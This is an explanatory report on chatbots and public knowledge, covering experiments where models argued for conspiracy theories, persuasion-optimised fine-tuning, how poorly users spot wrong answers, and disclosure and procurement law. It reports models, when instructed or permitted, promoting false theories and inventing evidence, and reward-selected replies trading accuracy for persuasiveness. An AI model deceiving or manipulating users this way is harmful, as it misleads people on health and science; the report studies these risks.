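The best evidence that chatbots can mislead people comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose whether a chatbot would argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again after the conversation. In the first three experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

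| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The chatbots were not consistently better at talking people out of conspiracy theories than into them. GPT-4o increased belief in a theory about as much as it reduced it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. Among the newer models, Claude had a larger effect when arguing for a theory, and Gemini when arguing against one. One participant was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour before talking to the standard GPT-4o, and 99% sure afterwards.

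Debunking produced more large changes than promotion. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and those arguments raised belief by almost two-thirds less. Debunking worked about as well as before.

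The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, GPT-4o didn't promote the theory as asked, often because it ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average change in the other conversations,

0.852x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives x ≈ 7.8 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for the drop from 11.9 to about 7.8, and the conversations in which it didn't comply for the rest. This split is only approximate, because the model may have complied less often with the least plausible theories.

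Arguments made mostly of accurate claims still produced a substantial average rise of 7.8 points. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, like the reply that mentions traces of DNA in vaccines without explaining them. A rule against false statements doesn't prevent this, so an owner also needs to check whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other models in the fourth experiment, where the researchers gave every model permission to invent evidence. It tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where they asked it to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. An owner can evidently build a capable model that resists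 such instructions, but the experiment doesn't show which part of OpenAI's training or instructions was responsible.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for a theory were told that the chatbot had misled them, and then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft finished at 10%. However, these participants got a detailed correction immediately, while people who read a wrong answer at home usually get no correction at all.

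The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut by 23.9 percentage points the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory. Promotion raised it by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, although the researchers measured intentions rather than real posts.

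All the participants began unsure, so the results may not apply to people with firm views. The chatbots were also following instructions to persuade. An ordinary mistake in a single answer would probably change beliefs less than a conversation designed to change them.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

An owner could also fine-tune a chatbot to be more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers compared the opinions of people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with those of a control group, and checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims.

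Researchers built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. With open Llama models, this method increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

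Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, an instruction to argue with facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple request to be persuasive. But under this instruction, the share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. It may have run out of well-supported claims and continued with weaker ones.

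The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Under those conditions, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A user would therefore read about 6.6 inaccurate claims, compared with 0.9 in an average conversation (5.6 claims, 16.0% inaccurate).

The false claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning models on successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing their persuasiveness. An owner could therefore probably remove many false claims without making a chatbot less convincing, which agrees with Costello and colleagues' result for debunking. But an owner who measures only persuasion,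 or something close to it, might not notice that accuracy is falling.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. But they were paid to take part, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Perhaps few people would argue about tax or transport with a chatbot for that long outside a study.

### Conversations about climate and vaccines

Most people who ask a chatbot about climate change aren't using one that was told to persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied more ordinary conversations. In the study, 4,088 Americans talked to a model from one of six companies, either about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. The proposals included alternative sources of energy and targets for cutting emissions.

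There is no correct answer to how fast a country should cut emissions, so the researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. The chatbots moved average opinions in directions broadly similar to those in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. This is mildly reassuring, although a chatbot could produce the same shift by means quite different from deliberation.

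The chatbots left the gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged, whereas the deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views. They appeared to differ only on emissions targets, and that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 12 topics.

The second result doesn't rule out that the choice of owner makes a difference. About 3,070 people discussed policy, or roughly 43 for each combination of the six models and 12 topics. Comparing groups that small can reveal a large difference between two chatbots on climate policy, but could easily miss a modest one.

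In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) studied 937 American adults who asked ChatGPT about one of six subjects, including COVID-19 vaccines and climate change. People rated more complex answers less favourably, but their attitudes to the subject became more positive after reading them. The researchers didn't randomly assign the complexity of the answers, so people already interested in the subject may have asked questions that drew more complex answers. If complexity did cause the change, a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could make it less likely to give some of its most effective explanations.

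### Spotting a wrong answer

In KFF's 2026 survey, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, the figure was 69%. Warren and colleagues' main experiment suggests that much of this confidence is misplaced.

Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a physics problem, houseplant care or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, some seriously. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating its accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate").

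People gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.776 and wrong ones 3.628. The gap of 0.148 is less than 4% of the scale's range. Both averages are above the midpoint, so people who saw a wrong answer tended to think it was more accurate than not.

The gap is also small compared with how much people's ratings varied. Warren and colleagues give it as 0.161 standard deviations. Suppose one person sees a correct answer and another sees a wrong one. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the first person gives the higher rating is

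Φ(0.161/√2) ≈ 0.55

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Guessing would give 0.50. The difference is statistically significant because the sample was large, but a person's rating says very little about whether an answer is right.

Some versions included a label or phrase expressing high or low confidence. Answers expressing high confidence averaged 3.77 and those expressing low confidence 3.62, almost the same gap as between correct and wrong answers. The two effects did not interact significantly, so a wrong answer with a high-confidence label would seem about as accurate as a correct answer with a low-confidence one. Such labels can help users only if the owner makes sure they match the chatbot's real accuracy.

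The experiment probably underestimates how well people can judge answers at home. Participants couldn't search the web, open a source or ask a follow-up question, and they hadn't chosen the subject. Someone who owns the houseplant or takes the drug might know more about it. But people at home also read many answers without checking them, and the screenshots are a fair test of how well they can judge those answers.

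When the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the gap in trust between correct and wrong answers grew to 1.9 standard deviations. Users are willing to distrust a chatbot that makes mistakes, but someone usually has to point out the mistakes.

### One change, millions of readers

An owner's edit to a system prompt can affect everyone who starts a conversation that day, as it did when xAI changed Grok's instructions in 2025, whereas a doctor with a mistaken belief about vaccines misleads only some of their own patients. If 10 million people each ask a chatbot one health question a month, an edit that raises its error rate from 5% to 6% causes 100,000 extra wrong answers a month, but no single user sees enough answers to notice the increase.

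When people use the same chatbot, they also have a harder time catching its errors by checking with each other. If two friends get the same wrong answer from it, their agreement feels like confirmation but adds no evidence. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that varied viewpoints help guard against collective blind spots.

Scale also makes it easier to correct a chatbot's errors. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, faster than any health agency could retrain thousands of doctors. But restoring a model changes only its future answers and doesn't correct the beliefs of people who read the previous ones.

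Nobody should expect an opinion poll to detect this sort of harm. As an illustration, take the 29% of American adults who use AI for health each month, or about 77 million people. Suppose 5% of them ask about a particular vaccine, 10% of those get a misleading answer, and the answer shifts their belief by 12 points, of which 40% lasts. About 385,000 people would then be almost five points more doubtful about the vaccine. The average across all adults would move by

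0.29 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 12 × 0.40 ≈ 0.007 points

on a 100-point scale, far too little for a survey to pick up. All the figures after the first are assumptions, and 12 points is about what GPT-4o achieved when it was trying to persuade people, so the real effect of an accidental error is probably smaller.

A KFF poll found that people who used social media or AI at least weekly for health information were more likely to endorse false claims about vaccines. This doesn't show that using chatbots led people to believe these claims, because the poll's headline result combines chatbots with social media, and people who already distrust doctors may turn to both.

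### How varied the answers are

Chatbots may also narrow what people know, even when their answers are correct. Some researchers predict a "knowledge collapse", in which people increasingly get their information from models that repeat the same few ideas. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this prediction by comparing the claims in answers from 27 systems with those on web pages from a Google search.

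They asked the systems about 155 topics in 200 different ways, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated a measure of diversity that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If a system makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If one claim takes up 85% of its output and the other three 5% each, D is only about 1.8, because most readers will see the same claim.

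Every system's claims were less diverse than those in the web search results. GPT-5, the most diverse system, scored 2,621 on average, while the search results scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The researchers call this gap a minimum because their method probably understated the diversity of the search results.

More encouragingly, diversity had risen over about three years in most of the model families, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of collapse. Giving a model web pages to use while answering raised its diversity substantially. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. In a comparison with Wikipedia, claims about five of eight countries reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language one.

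For scientific questions, more diversity isn't always better, because adding a false claim, like the claim that vaccines rewrite genes, also increases diversity. Diversity is valuable when several claims are true or the evidence is unsettled, as with the possible causes of a symptom or the origin of COVID-19. Wright and colleagues didn't score the claims for accuracy, and most of their topics were historical events, public figures and political issues. Their search baseline used up to 40 pages per topic, and hardly anyone reads that many. A person who opens only the top result may see fewer different claims than a chatbot would give them.

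### What people would otherwise read

Whether chatbots improve public knowledge depends on what they replace. YouGov found in 2026 that 24% of Americans turned first to a search engine for health information, 22% to a health professional, 12% to health websites, 12% to friends or family, 8% to AI tools and 5% to social media.

Whether a chatbot leaves someone better informed depends on the source they would have used otherwise. If a chatbot got 5% of questions about vaccines wrong, it would be an improvement for someone who would have relied on posts that are wrong 30% of the time, but worse for someone who would have asked a nurse who is wrong 2% of the time.

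On settled questions, chatbots often do better than the alternatives. They did well on vaccine questions in Siebielec and Raciborski's test, and in NPR's test they let false news stories pass less often than search engines did. Costello and colleagues' debunking results show that accurate answers can also change minds, including when the model was allowed to use only accurate claims. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which conversations with models helped address scepticism about climate change and vaccines.

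Part of the benefit may come from a chatbot's ability to respond to a person's own reason for doubt and explain things again in simpler words, at any hour. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs, sorted participants' comments into categories that include strong counterarguments, new information and a polite, non-judgmental manner. Other categories cover complaints that the AI only repeated familiar arguments or lacked personal experience.

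Chatbots also reach people who might otherwise ask nobody and simply guess. In the Pew survey from June 2026, 22% of adults used them because the information was free or cheap, and 18% because they were uncomfortable talking about the subject. KFF reported that 19% of people who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason.

These are good reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't measure one. A direct test would randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine for several months, then ask both groups factual questions about vaccines, diet and climate. It should also record what people asked and whether they saw a doctor, because a group could score higher on the quiz and still make worse health decisions.

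## Disclosure, outside checks and law

A chatbot's owner can look up which instructions it added to the system prompt, but a health agency that uses the chatbot may learn of the change from a patient's complaint. Buyers can narrow this gap in knowledge through contracts, regulators through laws, and researchers by testing what owners publish.

### What to ask an owner for

| Design choice | What to request | What large owners publish in late 2026 |
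|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of source, end date, languages, most-used websites | Short summaries from OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning | Behaviour rules, instructions to raters, tests for sycophancy and needless hedging | Detailed behaviour rules from OpenAI and Anthropic, shorter guidelines from Google |
| System prompt | Full text, anything the software adds, a dated change log | The core text from Anthropic; a collection from xAI that may be out of date |
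| Retrieval | Search suppliers, favoured and blocked sites, ranking policy | General descriptions, without the ranking rules |
| Results | Scores by model version, topic and language, with sample questions | General test scores, some by language, few by scientific topic |

The training-data summaries exist mainly because EU law requires them, and they can be hard to find. The Irish research group AIAL reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it found the summaries from Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral almost by accident, on separate pages. Its list has since grown to 80 summaries, which it scores in *GPAI Training Transparency*.

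The summaries also contain little detail. Maynard, who compares them on a personal website, found that Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered "yes" to every category of source, including licensed data, user data and synthetic data. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources. A health agency can't tell from a list of yeses whether a model learned more from medical journals or from supplement shops. California has its own disclosure law, but OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions there too, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

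Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest comparison of owners, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. The researchers had made several indicators stricter, which explains part of the fall. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

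The index is a year old and predates most of the EU summaries. It also measures openness rather than accuracy, so a company that scores 95 could still sell a chatbot that gets vaccine doses wrong. The most useful finding for buyers is that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those selling to the public, so customers with contracts can probably get information that ordinary users can't.

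### American purchasing rules

The US has no general federal law on the accuracy of chatbots, but it has rules for the ones its agencies buy. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

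The order's neutrality rule works partly as a disclosure rule, because sellers can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results.

That December, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, they can also ask for system prompts, tests for political bias, and accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages if necessary. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

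In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for checking existing contracts only weakly. A seller could supply all four compulsory items without testing any answers about vaccines, which supports the criticism.

Agencies have since written the principles into contracts in different ways. The model clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is strict. The contractor must document where the AI model is unreliable, give advance notice of material changes, and fix repeated inaccuracies at its own expense. The department can ask for the system prompts and withhold payment. But the contractor runs the tests for bias, and the clause sets no passing score.

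The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, revised its AI contract clause after companies objected to its drafts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause, which became mandatory on 19 October, drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or reduces truthfulness, and the government can suspend the model at any time.

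A day later the Pentagon issued guidance that kept both principles. It includes contract templates that military buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). An earlier Pentagon directive had called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes an objection that the deadline was unrealistic for "such a fundamentally difficult challenge".

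A chatbot that told a federal employee that mRNA vaccines rewrite DNA would violate the truth-seeking principle, but someone would have to notice the error and an official would have to agree that it was one. An official who judged answers against the CDC's rewritten page on vaccines and autism, for example, could mark a correct answer wrong.

Climate answers carry the same risk. In an AI plan published the day Trump signed the order, the White House told the government's standards agency to delete references to climate change and misinformation from its guidelines on AI risk. An official who regards climate science as a political cause could treat an accurate answer as ideological. None of these rules applies to the versions of ChatGPT or Grok that the public uses.

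### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, whoever buys them. Owners of general-purpose models, which include all the large chatbot models, must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that owners of the most advanced models must also address risks such as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users they are talking to an AI.

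The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The public can also submit complaints. An owner can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

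None of this makes a false answer about vaccines illegal, though a training-data summary might help explain an error after someone has found it. The Act contains accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, but an ordinary chatbot usually falls outside that category, and the EU has postponed many of the requirements until December 2027. The Act's definition of systemic risk does include large-scale harm to public health, so the AI Office could in principle investigate a leading model that consistently misled people about vaccines, but one wrong answer would not be enough.

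The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms and search engines, may be more useful. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing its service's systemic risks, including risks to physical and mental well-being.

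Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the law also requires independent audits and gives outside researchers access to data. Approved researchers can request internal data to study a systemic risk, and others have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A team studying ChatGPT's answers about vaccines could ask which sites it cited in those answers before and after an update, which outsiders cannot reliably work out today.

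The classification rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers the retrieval function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, the law would cover a false answer that came from a bad web page but might not cover the same answer if it came from the model's training.

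Climate misinformation is harder to bring under the DSA than vaccine misinformation. The law names public health as a risk, but climate misinformation would have to qualify through its effects on something else, such as public debate or elections.

### China's content rules

China regulates the answers themselves. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that endangers national security or spreads harmful false information. Owners must also take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. An owner that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report the matter. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment.

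China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in 2024 that sets out what an assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, most of them political, discriminatory, commercial or legal. One, which applies to medical information services and similar uses, is content that seriously contradicts scientific common knowledge or mainstream understanding. The chatbot's owner needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

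These rules come closest to banning a false answer about vaccines, but a model that gives one could easily pass the test. A 2,000-question bank needs at least 20 questions (1%) on a risk of this kind, and a model could fail all 20 and still reach the 90% needed to pass.

The same system can also suppress accurate answers. An owner in China would have good reason to stop its chatbot from mentioning the data that China did not share with the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origin of COVID-19.

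### Should governments require neutrality or accuracy?

People who want governments to set standards for chatbots' answers argue that competition and disclosure aren't enough. Users tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so competition won't reliably produce accurate ones. A company can publish a slanted system prompt and keep using it, and few people will read it before asking about a rash. Governments already forbid sellers from making false health claims about a supplement, and it seems odd to exempt a chatbot that makes the same claims. A government that buys a chatbot also has a duty not to spend public money on a product that misinforms its staff.

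The main objection is that whoever defines neutrality gains influence over the answers. For example, the only dogma the executive order names is one that the president's opponents tend to favour. A later president could keep the rest of the wording and name a different one. AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the order to China's state-driven approach. Both let officials decide which views count as improper, but the American order is less strict because companies can refuse government contracts and still sell to everyone else.

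Even the softer GSA clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reported that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase "could mean very different things to different people" and might become a code for excluding companies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could misuse even the wording about accuracy and objectivity, though the final version left less room for misuse than the drafts.

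Buyl and colleagues, who found that models' political judgements resemble those of their makers' regions, argue instead that neutrality is probably unachievable. They say regulators should therefore require owners to disclose the design choices that affect a model's ideology. Discover links this to the philosopher Chantal Mouffe's "agonistic pluralism", in which rival viewpoints compete openly. People would choose among chatbots with known leanings, much as they choose newspapers.

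Offering chatbots with different views works better for values than for facts. A reader can learn something from a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot on whether to tax carbon, but gains nothing when one chatbot reports the cause of global warming correctly and another denies it. Most people won't consult both anyway. Having several chatbots protects against one owner's mistake reaching everyone, but only if the owners don't share training data, search results and errors.

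The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, and US courts have not settled how far it protects a chatbot's output. A law that required every chatbot to be neutral would probably meet a serious constitutional challenge. A neutrality rule for government purchases is easier to defend, since the government can choose what it buys. Critics reply that an owner may retrain its only model to win a contract, which would change the answers everyone else gets. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition because it controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme, and a company could make a similar argument against a purchasing rule.

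The government's best answer is that an owner can give it a separate version of the chatbot with its own system prompt. That holds for instructions but much less for fine-tuning, because a separately fine-tuned version costs more to build and test than one with a different system prompt.

Disclosure rules raise the same problem to a lesser degree. xAI's lawsuit against California's training-data law includes a claim that the law compels speech. American courts generally accept requirements to publish plain facts about a product, such as ingredients, more readily than requirements to express a view. Trade secrets are a better reason to limit disclosure, though an owner can often protect them by showing sensitive documents to an auditor in confidence. But as Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) points out, confidential disclosure can't build the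 public trust that open publication can.

For the market as a whole, the case for disclosure and independent testing is stronger than the case for a neutrality mandate, because they let outsiders expose false answers without letting officials decide what is true. But a buyer has to decide whether a product is good enough for its own users, so it should require accuracy and tie that requirement to published, dated reviews instead of a general word like "objective".

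### A health agency buys a chatbot

Suppose a city's public health agency wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about vaccines, nutrition and heatwaves in English and Spanish. A software company offers one that runs on a large owner's model, so the software company is the deployer. The figures below are illustrative.

The agency starts by requesting documents covering everything in the table at the start of this section, plus a list of the deployer's own changes to the model and a year's record of updates and known errors. The deployer may not have the information held by the owner, so the agency may have to ask the owner directly. Vought warns in his guidance to federal agencies that sellers further from the developer usually have less information. The agency can accept a confidential copy of the system prompt but should not accept a refusal to provide one, because without it the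 agency could not tell whether a change in answers came from an edited instruction or a new model.

Next, doctors and scientists write the reference answers, using systematic reviews and the published positions of health agencies in several countries. Relying on the CDC alone would leave the answers open to political interference. The reviewing agency publishes the reference answers with their dates, so that a new director can't quietly change them. It keeps the test questions secret until the review is over, and runs the tests itself on the finished product, with its search and system prompt active.

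| Test, repeated in each language | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| 1,260 different questions that residents have asked | At most 2 dangerous answers |
| 200 settled questions and 200 open ones | Needless doubt on at most 10 settled questions; uncertainty stated on at least 180 open ones |
| 200 correct answers, each met with "I don't think that's right" | At most 4 abandoned |
| 100 wrong answers, each met with a sound correction | At least 90 corrected |
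| 100 questions, each asked by a supporter and a sceptic of vaccines | The same facts and confidence in at least 95 pairs |
| 300 statements with citations | The cited page supports at least 285 |

The test with supporters and sceptics adapts the paired prompts that federal agencies use to look for political bias. The supporter and the sceptic should get answers that differ only in tone, if at all. A chatbot that gave the sceptic more reasons for doubt would fail, even if it was equally warm to both.

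The size of the main test follows from the risk the agency will accept. Let a dangerous answer be one that could seriously harm a resident who followed it, and suppose the agency wants to reject a chatbot that gives one in 200 answers or more. If it allowed no dangerous answers at all, it would need about 600 questions, because a chatbot with that error rate has only a 5% chance of getting through them:

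0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

But a much better chatbot, with one dangerous answer in 1,000, would pass only 55% of the time (0.999⁶⁰⁰). The agency would turn away nearly half of the good products. Using more questions and allowing two failures solves this. With 1,260 questions, the expected number of dangerous answers is 6.3 for the bad chatbot and 1.26 for the good one. The chance of at most two is approximately

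e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

where m is the expected number. That gives 5% for the bad chatbot and 87% for the good one.

If two experts spend three minutes each on every answer, grading takes 126 hours per language. An agency that can't afford to test both languages should launch only in the one it tests, and not assume that the English result holds for Spanish. If the chatbot fails, the deployer can fix it and try again, but with new questions and a limit on attempts. A bad chatbot with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

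The contract must also cover updates. Seven days' notice after a harmful change, as in the GSA clause, is too slow for a public service. If the chatbot answers 2,000 questions a day and an update raises the rate of dangerous answers from 0.1% to 1%, residents would receive about 126 extra dangerous answers in that week. The seller would also have to recognise that the change was harmful before reporting it. The agency should require 14 days' notice of every change to the model, system prompt or search settings, along with access to the new version. It should then repeat a fixed part of the test on both versions and keep the old one until the new one passes.

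The owner may not tell the deployer about some changes, so each week a nurse checks 150 recent answers, chosen at random and with residents' names removed. If 1% of answers have become dangerous, a week's sample has about a 78% chance of including at least one. Residents can also report answers, and the agency then asks the chatbot each reported question ten more times to see whether the error recurs.

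The agency should be able to suspend the chatbot immediately, or block a single topic, and give residents a telephone number instead. The Energy Department's clause sets out useful next steps: written notice, time to correct the fault, withheld payment and finally termination. A dangerous error that recurs justifies suspension the same day. The agency should end the contract if the deployer can't correct the fault within the agreed period, if the chatbot fails the full test again, or if anyone has hidden a material change or biased the answers to sell a product.

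The contract should state that refusing to give a politically convenient answer is never a ground for withdrawal. If a new mayor dislikes what the chatbot tells parents about vaccines, the agency can ask its experts to review the evidence and publish their reasons, but the reference answer should change only if the evidence has changed.
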